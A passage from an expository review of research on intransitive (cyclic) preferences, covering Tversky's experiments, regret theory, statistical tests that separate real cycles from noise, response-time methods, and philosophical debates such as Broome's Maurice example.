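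In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two hypothetical applicants to admit to college. Each applicant had percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that intellectual ability would matter most, but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The brighter applicants were always worse on the other two qualities. After a pretest with ten applicants, he selected the 15 students whose choices roughly followed the threshold rule. He estimated how large a gap in ability each of them ignored, and used the estimates to build new sets of five applicants. About two weeks later, the students chose three times between each pair in their set.

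The students' majority choices formed cycles in 30.7 per cent of the possible triples. With only three choices per pair, some cycles would appear by chance even if every student satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky calculated that the figure would be about 19.9 per cent in that case. Under the threshold rule, the figure would be 30.2 per cent.

The total alone is not very impressive, since coin tosses would have produced cycles in a quarter of the triples. But they would not have produced the pattern in the students' choices. When two applicants ranked next to each other in ability, the students chose the less able one 140 times out of 180. Between the most and the least able of the five, they chose the most able 43 times out of 45.

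### What the pretests allow one to infer

Tversky selected the students and designed the options to produce cycles, so his experiments cannot show how common cycles are. In the first experiment, six of the eight students who took the main test had cycles, but a pretest had selected those eight from a group of 18. The proportion in the full group is also unknown, because some of the ten who failed the pretest might have had cycles among gambles with different spacing. Tversky wrote that he was asking whether, and under what conditions, reliable cycles could be produced, rather than whether preferences are transitive in general.

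The selection does not undermine the evidence about the students who passed. A student who answered by tossing a coin would have had a 5 in 32 chance of passing the first pretest, so about three of 18 such students would have passed. But the main experiment counted only new choices, in which they would have had no tendency to repeat the cycle.

Another experiment, with 36 new students, shows that the cycles depended on how far apart the chances and prizes were. Tversky gave the students the pretest with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 students met the criterion. Only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and only 8 did when he reduced the gaps between prizes from 25 cents to 10. If all 36 had chosen by tossing a coin, between five and six would have met it on average, so only the original set produced clearly more cycles than guessing would.

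The students did not notice their cycles. In an interview after the first experiment, one described the threshold rule almost exactly, saying that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." The students in that experiment were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. After the second experiment, a few emphatically denied having cycles and asked to see the record. One of them decided that he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the threshold rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

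Tversky offered several explanations for their confidence. People regard transitivity as a principle of logic, so they are reluctant to admit breaking it. They can also explain a cycle as a change of taste. And in ordinary life they often make decisions in sequence. Someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y is usually committed to z, and may never compare it with x.

He doubted that the students were being irrational. Comparing complicated options is hard, and a shortcut that ignores small differences usually comes close to what a person wants. The shortcut failed in his experiments because he had designed the options to exploit it.

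### Cycles without ignoring anything

The threshold rule discards information, since the employer disregards a one-step gap in intelligence completely. But someone who takes every difference into account can have the same cycle. Suppose the employer cubes the difference in intelligence, leaves the difference in experience as it is, and adds the two. With $e = 1$, her strengths of preference are:

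- $v(x,y) = (2-3)^3 + (6-4) = -1 + 2 = 1$, so she prefers x to y.
- $v(y,z) = (3-4)^3 + (4-2) = -1 + 2 = 1$, so she prefers y to z.
- $v(x,z) = (2-4)^3 + (6-2) = -8 + 4 = -4$, so she prefers z to x.

This is a case of Tversky's additive difference model. The version that produced the boyfriend cycles applied one function $f$ to the difference in scores on every quality. The full model allows each quality to have its own scale and its own function:

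$$v(x,y) = \sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i) - u_i(y_i)\big).$$

Here $u_i$ turns a score on quality $i$ into its subjective value, and $\phi_i$ turns a difference in value into an advantage or disadvantage. Each $\phi_i$ is continuous and increasing, and $\phi_i(-d) = -\phi_i(d)$. The threshold rule is an extreme case, in which $\phi$ for intelligence stays at zero up to $e$ and then jumps so high that experience can't outweigh it.

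Tversky proved when a person who follows this model is safe from cycles. It depends on how many qualities the options differ in:

- **One quality.** Her preferences are always transitive.
- **Two qualities.** Her preferences are transitive if and only if $\phi_1(d) = \phi_2(td)$ for some positive number $t$.
- **Three or more qualities.** Her preferences are transitive if and only if every $\phi_i$ is linear, so that $\phi_i(d) = t_i d$ for some positive $t_i$.

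If the options have only one quality, she prefers whichever has more of it. If they have two, the condition means that she trades one quality for the other at the same rate, whatever the size of the gap. A lead of $d$ on the first quality always makes up for a deficit of up to $td$ on the second. She therefore ranks options as if she multiplied the first value by $t$ and added the second.

The employer who cubes differences in intelligence breaks this condition. For her, one extra point of intelligence is worth one point of experience, but two extra points are worth eight. She therefore prefers two extra points of experience to one of intelligence, but two extra points of intelligence to four of experience. If she cubed differences in experience too, the condition would hold with $t = 1$, and she would prefer x to y, y to z and x to z.

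With three qualities, even using the same function for each isn't enough. The condition for two qualities must already hold for every pair of them, so with suitable units all the functions become the same function $\phi$. Now compare three options:

1. Option y is better than x by $a$ on the first quality and worse by $a$ on the third. The two differences cancel out, so she is indifferent between x and y.
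2. Option z is better than y by $b$ on the second quality and worse by $b$ on the third, so she is indifferent between y and z.
3. If her preferences are transitive, she must also be indifferent between x and z. But z is better than x by $a$ on the first quality and by $b$ on the second, and worse by $a + b$ on the third, so this requires $\phi(a) + \phi(b) = \phi(a+b)$.

Among continuous increasing functions, only linear ones satisfy this for all $a$ and $b$. Cubing does not satisfy it, so the girl who cubes differences prefers Joey to Billy even though their totals are equal.

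The theorem guarantees that a non-linear function produces a cycle somewhere among the possible options, but not necessarily among the few that a person faces. Tversky pointed out that a researcher who does not know the form of the functions may have great difficulty finding the cycle.

Tversky gave reasons why people might compare options quality by quality instead of valuing each option separately. It is easier to judge how much brighter one candidate is than another than to judge the combined worth of a candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. Comparing this way also makes it easy to spot an option that is slightly better in every respect. And people can cancel out differences that are roughly equal. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that the better style of one offsets the better location of the other, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth the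 extra money.

He thought that the way people receive information affects which method they use. Voters are more likely to form an overall opinion of each candidate if each one makes a single speech covering all the issues, and more likely to compare candidates issue by issue if they debate one issue at a time. On this account, the same voter could have a consistent ranking after the speeches and cyclic preferences after the debate.

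### One number for each pair

A pairwise preference function $v$ can be any function that changes sign when the two options swap places, so it does not have to come from adding up qualities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues interpret a value near zero as a difficult choice.

A utility function is the special case in which $v(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$. Strengths of preference then add along a chain, so that $v(x,z) = v(x,y) + v(y,z)$. If $v(x,y)$ and $v(y,z)$ are both 1, then $v(x,z)$ must be 2. Without a utility function, $v(x,z)$ could be −1, which makes a cycle in which x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

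If a person has finitely many options and a complete set of preferences, some function of this kind always represents them. An observer can write 1 for every preference, −1 for its reverse and 0 for every tie. For infinitely many options, as when goods come in any quantity, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1974 proof by the economist Wayne Shafer that a continuous pairwise function still exists if preferences are complete, continuous and strictly convex, even if they are not transitive. Strictly convex roughly means that people like mixtures.

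Hanson's complaint about attributing preferences without limit applies here too, so a theory has to restrict $v$ before it can predict anything. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, assumed that people prefer more of a good to less, and used functions of this kind to study spending recorded in the UK Family Expenditure Survey. The data contradicted a model in which households maximise utility functions and supported a model with pairwise functions. Because the second model allows more patterns of spending than the first, its better fit is only modest evidence that households have cyclic preferences.

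### Regret

Regret theory makes sharper predictions by restricting the function. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced it in 1982, and Bell published a similar idea that year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. A person who learns that the gamble she turned down would have paid more feels worse about what she got. If she anticipates this feeling, she may give up some money to avoid it.

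She therefore compares two gambles event by event. Suppose that in event $s$, which has probability $p_s$, gamble A pays $a_s$ and gamble B pays $b_s$. Her strength of preference for A over B is

$$V(A,B) = \sum_s p_s\, v(a_s, b_s).$$

This has the same form as the additive difference model, with events instead of qualities. The function $v$ changes sign when the two payoffs swap places, and it increases with the payoff she receives. The distinctive assumption is regret aversion. For any payoffs $a > b > c$,

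$$v(a,c) > v(a,b) + v(b,c).$$

She therefore regrets one large shortfall more than two smaller shortfalls that add up to it. Her regret at getting £3 instead of £10 is greater than her regret at getting £3 instead of £5 plus her regret at getting £5 instead of £10. If the smaller regrets always added up to the large one, $v$ would be a difference in utilities and she would maximise expected utility.

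Regret theory does not require preferences to be transitive, but it keeps much of the structure of expected utility theory. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derived a version of the theory for choices between two options. His axioms were similar to those the statistician Leonard Savage had used for expected utility, but he dropped transitivity and strengthened some of the others.

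The following three lotteries come from an experiment in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991). A single draw determines what each lottery would pay.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10.00 | £3.00 | £3.00 | £5.80 |
| B | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1.00 | £5.55 |
| C | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 |

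Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, show how regret can produce a cycle here by cubing the differences in payoff, which satisfies regret aversion:

- $V(A,B) = 0.4(2.5)^3 + 0.3(-4.5)^3 + 0.3(2)^3 \approx -18.7$, so she prefers B to A.
- $V(B,C) = 0.4(2.5)^3 + 0.3(2.5)^3 + 0.3(-4)^3 \approx -8.3$, so she prefers C to B.
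- $V(A,C) = 0.4(5)^3 + 0.3(-2)^3 + 0.3(-2)^3 = 45.2$, so she prefers A to C.

She prefers B to A because of the middle column, where A would leave her £4.50 worse off. She prefers C to B because of the last column, where B would leave her £4 worse off. But she prefers A to C, because with C she has a 40 per cent chance of missing out on £5.

With these lotteries, regret can produce a cycle in only one direction. If she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, then $V(A,B)$, $V(B,C)$ and $V(C,A)$ would all be positive, which is impossible because their sum is negative. In the first column, A pays more than B and B pays more than C, so the column contributes $0.4\,[v(10, 7.5) + v(7.5, 5) - v(10, 5)]$ to the sum, and regret aversion makes this negative. The order from best to worst is B, C, A in the middle column and C, A, B in the last, so their contributions are negative for the same reason. Counting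 wins predicts this impossible cycle, because A pays more than B in 70 per cent of draws, B pays more than C in 70 per cent, and C pays more than A in 60 per cent.

A defender of regret could say that there was never really a cycle, because getting £3 when £7.50 was possible is a different outcome from getting £3 when £5 was possible. This redescribes the outcomes in the same way as the slices of cake were redescribed for the polite guest. It is less open to the objection that it could excuse any cycle, because regret aversion predicts one cycle in advance and rules out its reverse.

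### The 1991 experiment

Loomes and colleagues were partly trying to explain a finding from earlier experiments called preference reversal. People often choose a good chance of a modest prize (B) over a small chance of a large one (A), but put a higher price on A. Suppose someone chooses B over A, but values A at £6 and B at £4. She then seems to prefer A to a certain £5, and a certain £5 to B, which makes a cycle. But she might think differently when naming a price than when choosing, and several economists had argued that the methods used to elicit prices could produce reversals even in people with transitive preferences. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked people only to choose between pairs of options, without naming prices.

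The researchers divided 200 people into two groups and gave each group five sets of three lotteries, along with some other questions. Each person took a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. After answering all 20 questions, they rolled a twenty-sided die to decide which answer would count, and the ticket determined how much the lottery chosen in that answer paid. To reduce mistakes, the researchers let people look back and change their answers, and usually printed the three questions about a set on the same page.

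Between 14 and 29 per cent of the answers to each set formed a cycle. In all ten sets, more people had the cycle that regret theory predicts than the reverse, and the difference was significant in seven. With the three lotteries above, 28 people out of 100 had the predicted cycle and one had the reverse. Over all the answers, 98 people had cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 had them only in the other direction, 11 had both kinds and 72 had none.

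Loomes and colleagues argued that random mistakes should produce both kinds of cycle equally often, so mistakes could not explain such a lopsided result. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, disagreed. They ran two new experiments and estimated how often people made errors and how many people had each pattern of preferences. A model that allowed for people with real cycles fitted the first experiment no better than one in which everyone's preferences were transitive. They concluded from both experiments that the cycles were due to random error.

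Errors can produce more cycles in one direction than the other if many people share the same ranking and find some pairs harder than others. In another of the 1991 sets, A offered a 30 per cent chance of £15, B a 55 per cent chance of £7 and C a 70 per cent chance of £6. Half of the 100 people who saw this set ranked C above B and B above A. Someone with this ranking produces the predicted cycle with one mistake, choosing A over C, but the reverse cycle takes two, choosing A over B and B over C. The predicted cycle appeared in 23 people's choices and the reverse in nobody's.

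Birnbaum and Schmidt show that two explanations fit these answers. One is that 23 per cent of people really had the cycle. The other is that everyone had transitive preferences, but people made errors 1 per cent of the time when choosing between A and B, 9 per cent between B and C, and 31 per cent between A and C. The last figure seems high, because most people on this account rank A and C furthest apart, which should make the choice easy. People may waver more between A and C because these two differ most in their prizes and chances.

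Asking people only once about each pair of three options cannot settle whether any of them have cyclic preferences. The eight possible patterns of answers give only seven independent frequencies, while a model that assumes everyone has transitive preferences has eight adjustable numbers, five for the shares of the six possible rankings and three for the error rates. The model can therefore fit many results that real cycles would also produce, so a good fit is weak evidence that nobody has cyclic preferences.

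Another objection is that the layout of the lotteries may have caused the cycles. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt, participants in some of these studies saw B's £7.50 in two columns when they compared it with A, but in one column when they compared it with C. If people give more weight to a prize that appears twice, B looks better against A than against C, which could produce the predicted cycle without any regret. Starmer and Sugden tested this explanation in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998). They repeated the original experiments, found the same lopsided pattern, and concluded that split columns were not the cause.

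Birnbaum and Schmidt used the lotteries in the table above, with dollars instead of pounds, but kept the columns the same for every pair and asked every question once in each of two rounds. Of 313 students in California, only 7 or 8 per cent gave the predicted cycle in any one round, compared with 28 per cent in 1991, and only two students gave it in both. Of 103 students in Germany, three gave it in both. However, the incentives were weaker than in 1991, when everyone played a lottery for real. Only ten of the Californians could win a prize from one of their choices, and the German students received a flat fee.

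## Telling a real preference cycle from noise or changed circumstances

Someone who chooses Billy over Joey, Joey over Micky and Micky over Billy may have cyclic preferences, but she may instead have a consistent ranking and have made a mistake, or her ranking may have changed between choices. To rule out mistakes and changed rankings, researchers ask people the same questions many times and look for patterns that neither could produce.

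### Mistakes and changes of mind

Suppose a girl always ranks Billy first, Joey second and Micky third, but picks the wrong boy in 10 per cent of her choices. If she answers one question about each pair, she can produce a cycle in two ways:

- She chooses Billy over Joey, Joey over Micky and Micky over Billy. This takes one mistake and has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 per cent.
- She chooses Joey over Billy, Micky over Joey and Billy over Micky. This takes two mistakes and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent.

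She therefore seems to have a cycle 9 per cent of the time, and nine times out of ten it is the same one.

If she answers each question many times, the mistakes matter less. She will choose Billy over Micky in about 90 per cent of trials, so her choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. In the long run this holds for any error rate below a half, but experiments are short. Suppose two boys seem so alike to her that she makes a mistake 40 per cent of the time. Over 12 trials, there is a 16 per cent chance that most of her choices will be mistakes. Over 20 trials, the chance is still 13 per cent.

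Changes of mind are harder to detect, because they can violate weak stochastic transitivity however many trials there are. Suppose a girl makes no mistakes but has three rankings, each of which she holds a third of the time:

1. Billy, Joey, Micky
2. Joey, Micky, Billy
3. Micky, Billy, Joey

This is Condorcet's paradox with moods in place of voters, so she makes each of Foster's three choices two thirds of the time. Although she has a consistent ranking at every moment, a third of her sets of three answers will be cyclic if her mood changes at random before every question, which is more than if she answered by tossing coins.

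### The triangle inequality

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. However often the girl changes her ranking, the probabilities of those three choices therefore add up to at most 2. If $p(x,y)$ is the probability that she chooses $x$ over $y$, then $p(z,x) = 1 - p(x,z)$, and the limit becomes

$$p(x,y) + p(y,z) - p(x,z) \leq 1.$$

This is the triangle inequality, and it must hold whichever options we call $x$, $y$ and $z$. The girl with three rankings only just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

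Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that researchers should test this inequality instead of weak stochastic transitivity. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Regenwetter's team found that data from many published experiments met the inequality, even where they violated weak stochastic transitivity.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) report in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Regenwetter and others had already reached this conclusion about Tversky's gambles in 2006. Adding up the triangle inequalities along the chain gives a limit of 3 for the sum of the four neighbouring probabilities minus the probability of choosing gamble 1 over gamble 5. For the student who chose gamble 1 over gamble 5 in only 15 per cent of trials, the total is 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 3.10. With 20 trials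 per pair, the excess amounts to two choices out of a hundred, which could easily be chance.

Iverson and Falmagne (1985) kept weak stochastic transitivity as the standard but disputed Tversky's statistics. When they allowed each of the eight students to have a different consistent ranking, they found a significant violation in only one. However, Iverson, Myung and Karabatsos reanalysed the data in 2006 using Bayesian methods and, according to Birnbaum and Gutierrez, concluded that the data did violate weak stochastic transitivity. If that conclusion is right, random mistakes around a fixed ranking cannot explain Tversky's results, but changing rankings still might.

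Two participants in a later experiment show what each condition can rule out. Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) asked 30 people to choose repeatedly between lotteries that offered a prize of between \$400 and \$500. The larger the prize, the smaller the chance of winning it, from 41 per cent for \$400 down to 29 per cent for \$500. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report these choices:

| Participant | Choices | Frequencies | Sum |
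|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | \$500 over \$475, \$475 over \$450, \$450 over \$500 | 55%, 80%, 60% | 1.95 |
| 27 | \$400 over \$425, \$425 over \$450, \$450 over \$400 | 65%, 90%, 60% | 2.15 |

Both participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. Participant 26's choices still satisfy the triangle inequality, because 0.55 + 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.95, which is below the limit of 1, so a mixture of rankings could explain them. Participant 27's choices violate it, because 0.65 + 0.90 − 0.40 = 1.15.

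A person can exceed the limit without having cyclic preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone with a fixed ranking who makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time on each of the two neighbouring pairs and 25 per cent of the time on the remaining pair. This person's total is also 1.15 (0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75).

Violating both conditions, as participant 27 did, is stronger evidence of a real cycle than violating only one. Suppose a person changes rankings and also makes mistakes, with an error rate for each pair that is below a half and does not depend on the current ranking. Mistakes then pull every frequency towards 50 per cent. If all three choices in a cycle have frequencies above a half, mistakes must have lowered their sum, which could not have been more than 2 without them. So no mixture of rankings with mistakes of this kind can violate both conditions in the long run. But participant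 27 made each choice only about 20 times, and the excess over 2 amounts to three answers out of 60.

Meeting the triangle inequality doesn't rule out a real cycle either. Someone who has a cycle over three options but follows it in only 60 per cent of her choices between each pair has a sum of 1.8, which is below the inequality's limit of 2.

### Answers given together

Frequencies also don't show which answers a person gave at the same time. Suppose the girl with three rankings keeps each one for a whole afternoon, while another girl has Foster's cycle on two afternoons out of three and the reverse cycle on the third. Both choose Billy over Joey, Joey over Micky and Micky over Billy two thirds of the time. But if someone asks about all three pairs in one afternoon, the first girl never gives a cycle and the second always does.

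Birnbaum has criticised tests of the triangle inequality because they assume that a person's answers are independent of one another. Regenwetter and his colleagues have defended this assumption. In *Risky decision making*, Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) found that the assumption failed in their own data.

Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model, which he also used to reanalyse Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries. It analyses each person's answers as a set, assumes her preferences stay fixed during a session, and gives each pair its own error rate $e$. A person shown the same pair twice reverses her choice if she makes exactly one mistake, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. If 32 per cent of people reverse their choice between A and C, the error rate must be 20 per cent, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

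Once researchers know the error rate, they can estimate how many people really prefer A. Someone who prefers A will choose it twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and someone who prefers C will choose A twice by mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If 34 per cent of people choose A both times, half of them all must really prefer it. If only 4 per cent choose A both times, nobody really prefers it. Researchers can use the same reasoning for three pairs at once to estimate how many people have each of the six rankings and each of the two cycles. Having each person answer every question twice avoids the problem with the 1991 regret experiment, in which a model without any cycles had enough adjustable numbers to fit almost anything.

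Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this model in two experiments, in which hundreds of people chose between Tversky's gambles. They were also testing the priority heuristic, a theory that predicts most people will have cycles among these gambles. According to this theory, people compare two gambles by their worst outcomes, then by their chances of winning, and then by their prizes, stopping at the first large enough difference. Tversky's gambles all have the same worst outcome, winning nothing, so here the theory works like his threshold rule, with a threshold of 10 percentage points for the chance of winning. It predicts that people will choose a 29 per cent chance over a 38 per cent chance, and 38 per cent over 46 per cent, but 46 per cent over 29 per cent.

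Very few people repeated a cycle. Cycles were slightly more common when people saw the chances as pie charts without numbers, which is close to how Tversky presented them, but still rare. Most of the few people who seemed to have cycles combined chances and prizes in ways that Tversky's threshold rule doesn't allow.

The 2016 experiment looked for cycles where people fail to notice that one gamble is better than another.

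| Gamble | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| A | 90% chance of \$96, 5% of \$14, 5% of \$12 |
| B | 90% chance of \$96, 10% of \$12 |
| C | 85% chance of \$96, 5% of \$90, 10% of \$12 |

Gamble A is the same as gamble B except that it sometimes pays \$14 instead of \$12, and B is the same as gamble C except that it sometimes pays \$96 instead of \$90. Yet in an earlier experiment, about 70 per cent of undergraduates preferred gambles like C to gambles like A. People with that preference would have a cycle if they could also see that A was better than B, and B better than C. Birnbaum and colleagues concluded that very few, if any, of their participants had such a cycle. They also found that people chose the worse gamble less often as the experiment went on. Such changes of mind can create false cycles when researchers pool answers from different times.

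The model confirmed some cycles among Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, so it is not biased against finding them. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum later tested individuals in the same kind of experiment and found that 7 out of 22 had cyclic preferences at least part of the time. The results for Tversky's gambles are therefore good evidence that cycles are rare among those gambles, but not that they are rare in general.

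### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani try to separate preferences from noise by measuring how long people take to choose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first circulated their study in 2022 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. They assume that whenever a person compares $x$ with $y$, the strength of preference she feels is

$$v(x,y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $v$ is a pairwise preference function and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero. She chooses $x$ if the result is positive and $y$ if it is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster she chooses. Her preference, by definition, is whichever way $v$ points.

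Choice frequencies alone can be misleading about $v$. Suppose someone leans towards $x$ 60 per cent of the time, with a strength of 1, and towards $y$ 40 per cent of the time, with a strength of 3. Her average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so she prefers $y$ even though she usually chooses $x$. Her response times show this, because she chooses $y$ faster.

The researchers conclude that a person prefers $x$ if, for every time limit $t$, she is at least as likely to choose $x$ within $t$ as to choose $y$ within $t$, and more likely for some $t$. The proof uses the fact that

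$$v(x,y) = \int_0^\infty \big[P(\text{leans to } x \text{ by more than } s) - P(\text{leans to } y \text{ by more than } s)\big]\,ds.$$

Because stronger leanings produce faster choices, leaning to $x$ by more than $s$ is the same as choosing $x$ within some time limit. If $x$ is chosen at least as often as $y$ within every time limit, the integrand is never negative, so $v(x,y)$ can't be negative. The researchers don't need to know the shape of the noise or exactly how strength affects speed.

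Defining preference by average strength also deals with people who change rankings. If someone moves between several utility functions, her average strength of preference for $x$ over $y$ is the difference between their average utilities, and such differences cannot form a cycle. The girl with three rankings might give her favourite boy a utility of 2, the next 1 and the last 0. All three boys then average 1, so on this definition she is indifferent among them.

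Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments. In Kalenscher's, people made each choice 20 times in a brain scanner, with four seconds to decide each time. In the other, Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015) asked 60 people to make 20 different choices between lotteries. They presented each choice 12 times in each of four conditions, so each person made 960 choices. The conditions differed in how the lotteries were displayed and whether there was a time limit.

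For participant 26, the test found a preference for \$500 over \$475 and for \$475 over \$450, but not for \$450 over \$500, so the apparent cycle might be noise. For participant 27, it found all three preferences, so the researchers count the cycle as real.

In Davis-Stober's experiment, they could identify every preference along 21 per cent of the possible cycles. On average, 19 per cent of each person's identifiable cycles were real by their test, with individuals ranging from 2 to 40 per cent. In Kalenscher's experiment, they could identify every preference along 54 per cent of the possible cycles. An average of 14 per cent of these per person were real, with individuals ranging from 0 to 50 per cent.

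The 2024 version adds a simpler check, based on response times. If cycles come from noise, they should usually include a slow choice, because people choose slowly when they are nearly indifferent. A choice counted as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their median time for all choices. In Davis-Stober's experiment, 54 per cent of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity consisted entirely of fast choices, and in Kalenscher's 90 per cent did.

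The argument depends on faster choices reflecting stronger preferences. Psychologists have found in many kinds of task that people choose faster when the choice is easier, but a bored participant can also press a button quickly without looking. People also get faster with practice, so if someone's preferences change during an experiment, her fastest choices may mostly reflect what she preferred towards the end.

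It is also doubtful whether 12 or 20 repetitions are enough. The proof applies to exact probabilities, but the researchers had to estimate them from a few response times. If a participant chose an option only once, the researchers had only one response time for that choice. In the 2023 version, they apply the test to these estimates as if they were exact.

If a participant has no preference between two lotteries, tosses a coin for each of 12 choices and takes a random amount of time over each, there is a 45 per cent chance that she will pass the test for preferring one of them. She passes if, when her choices are counted from fastest to slowest, one lottery never falls behind the other. With 20 choices, the chance is 35 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because the researchers smoothed the response times first, but they suggest that the test will often find preferences that don't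 exist.

If she tossed a coin for each of the three pairs among three lotteries, with 12 repetitions she would pass the test on all three about 9 per cent of the time. A quarter of those cases would be cycles, the same proportion as without the test. The reported 19 and 14 per cent are not reassuringly different from a quarter, especially as they include longer cycles, which are less likely to occur by chance. Restricting the analysis to preferences that the test could identify made little difference, as 21 and 15 per cent of all possible cycles in the two experiments violated weak stochastic transitivity. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues see little reason to think that real cycles are rarer where the test was inconclusive, but the shares would also be similar if the test failed to remove noise.

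Tversky's cycles ran in a consistent direction, which helped to rule out chance, but the directions in these experiments are mixed. Several of the most common cycles in Kalenscher's experiment run the way Tversky predicted, with people choosing the larger prize when two lotteries are close and the better chance when they are far apart. The most common three-lottery cycle in Davis-Stober's experiment runs the other way, as does participant 27's. The 2023 version also lists a four-lottery cycle and its reverse, and attributes each to more than half of the participants with identifiable preferences. These figures are hard to reconcile, because nobody can have both cycles.

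Other researchers have found cycles in Kalenscher's data by comparing models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that, in an analysis by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter, models allowing cycles best described 7 of the 30 participants. Ranyard and colleagues found that a model based on Tversky's additive differences fitted 14 of the participants well. Some of these people therefore probably had real cycles, but the response times do not yet give a reliable estimate of how many. In a better test, researchers would use fewer lotteries and many more repetitions, and predict the direction of the cycles in advance.

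### The prisoner and the bohemian

Experimenters can mix up the order of the questions so that tiredness or hunger does not affect one pair more than another. Outside the laboratory, circumstances often change along with the options, which can create a cycle without any noise. For example, the jailer in the 2008 discussion might offer the prisoner two of food, water and a book at each visit, and the prisoner might always take whichever he has gone without for longer.

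| Visit | Hours without food | Hours without water | Hours without a book | Offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 2 | 6 | 4 | food or water | water |
| Noon | 6 | 4 | 8 | water or book | book |
| 4 p.m. | 10 | 8 | 4 | book or food | food |

In the jailer's notes, the prisoner chooses water over food, a book over water, and food over a book, which is a cycle. But at each visit he ranks all three consistently. At 8 a.m., for example, he prefers water to a book and a book to food. He has a utility function, but it depends on how long he has gone without each thing as well as on what the jailer offers. The jailer could check this by asking him about all three pairs at 8 a.m., then picking one pair at random and giving him the item he chose from it.

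Response times would not help a jailer tell whether a prisoner's apparent preference cycle came from changed circumstances. If the jailer always offered food and water just after breakfast, the prisoner would choose water quickly every time, and the jailer would correctly conclude that the prisoner prefers water at that hour. His mistake would be to combine that preference with preferences from other hours.

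Foster's bohemian, who tires of security once he has it, differs from the prisoner because he also learns something. Another reader pointed out that he had overestimated security. He may have preferred security as he imagined it to the bohemian life, and the bohemian life to security as he found it, which is not a cycle. The same reader added that it is not much of a loop unless the man repeats it. If he took another tiring job, knowing how dull he would find the result, ignorance would no longer explain his choice.

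He might still say that his circumstances had changed. Ten years of security can make adventure attractive, just as ten hours without food makes food attractive. Foster wondered whether the best life for such a man would alternate between security and adventure. If he prefers alternating to having either one all the time, his ranking of whole lives can be consistent.

This defence works best when somebody can measure the circumstance without looking at the choice, as a jailer can by counting the hours since a prisoner last ate. It is much less convincing to say that the girl who chose Micky over Billy must have been in the mood for Micky, if the only evidence for the mood is that she chose him.

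### When two options count as different

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice, who seems to have cyclic preferences even though his circumstances stay the same.

1. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him.
2. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him.
3. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the Alps.

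Maurice can say that he is comparing four options, not three, because staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the Alps but not if he has turned down Rome. His ranking is then consistent. From best to worst, it is: staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, going to the Alps, and staying at home instead of going to the Alps.

Broome saw that anyone with a cycle could defend it like this, so he proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether Maurice has a cycle therefore depends on whether it is rational for him to care about this kind of cowardice. The girl with the boyfriend cycle could likewise distinguish between choosing Billy over Joey and choosing Billy over Micky if she had a good reason. Perhaps Micky is her best friend's brother, and turning him down would cause trouble.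 If she has no such reason, choosing Billy counts as the same outcome in both cases, and her cycle is real.

On this view, we have to decide what it is rational to care about before we can tell whether preferences are transitive. Broome used this against followers of David Hume who hold that preferences must be consistent but that no preference is irrational in itself. If it can be rational to care about any difference between options, Maurice can always redescribe his options to make his preferences consistent, so requiring consistency rules out nothing.

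Maurice also can never choose between the two ways of staying at home, because he has turned down either Rome or the Alps and can't swap one refusal for the other. Part of his redescribed ranking therefore cannot show up in his choices. This matters little to philosophers who think of preferences as judgements, since they can ask him what he prefers, but it is a bigger problem for economists who define preferences by choices.

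Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, argues that the role of transitivity in a model should depend on what the model is for. He rejects the idea that one true theory of rationality could settle whether preferences must be transitive. A travel agent forecasting Maurice's bookings could treat staying at home as a single option and accept that his preferences cycle. A friend helping him choose a holiday would do better to ask why he keeps bringing up cowardice.

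### Whether any behaviour can count as maximising

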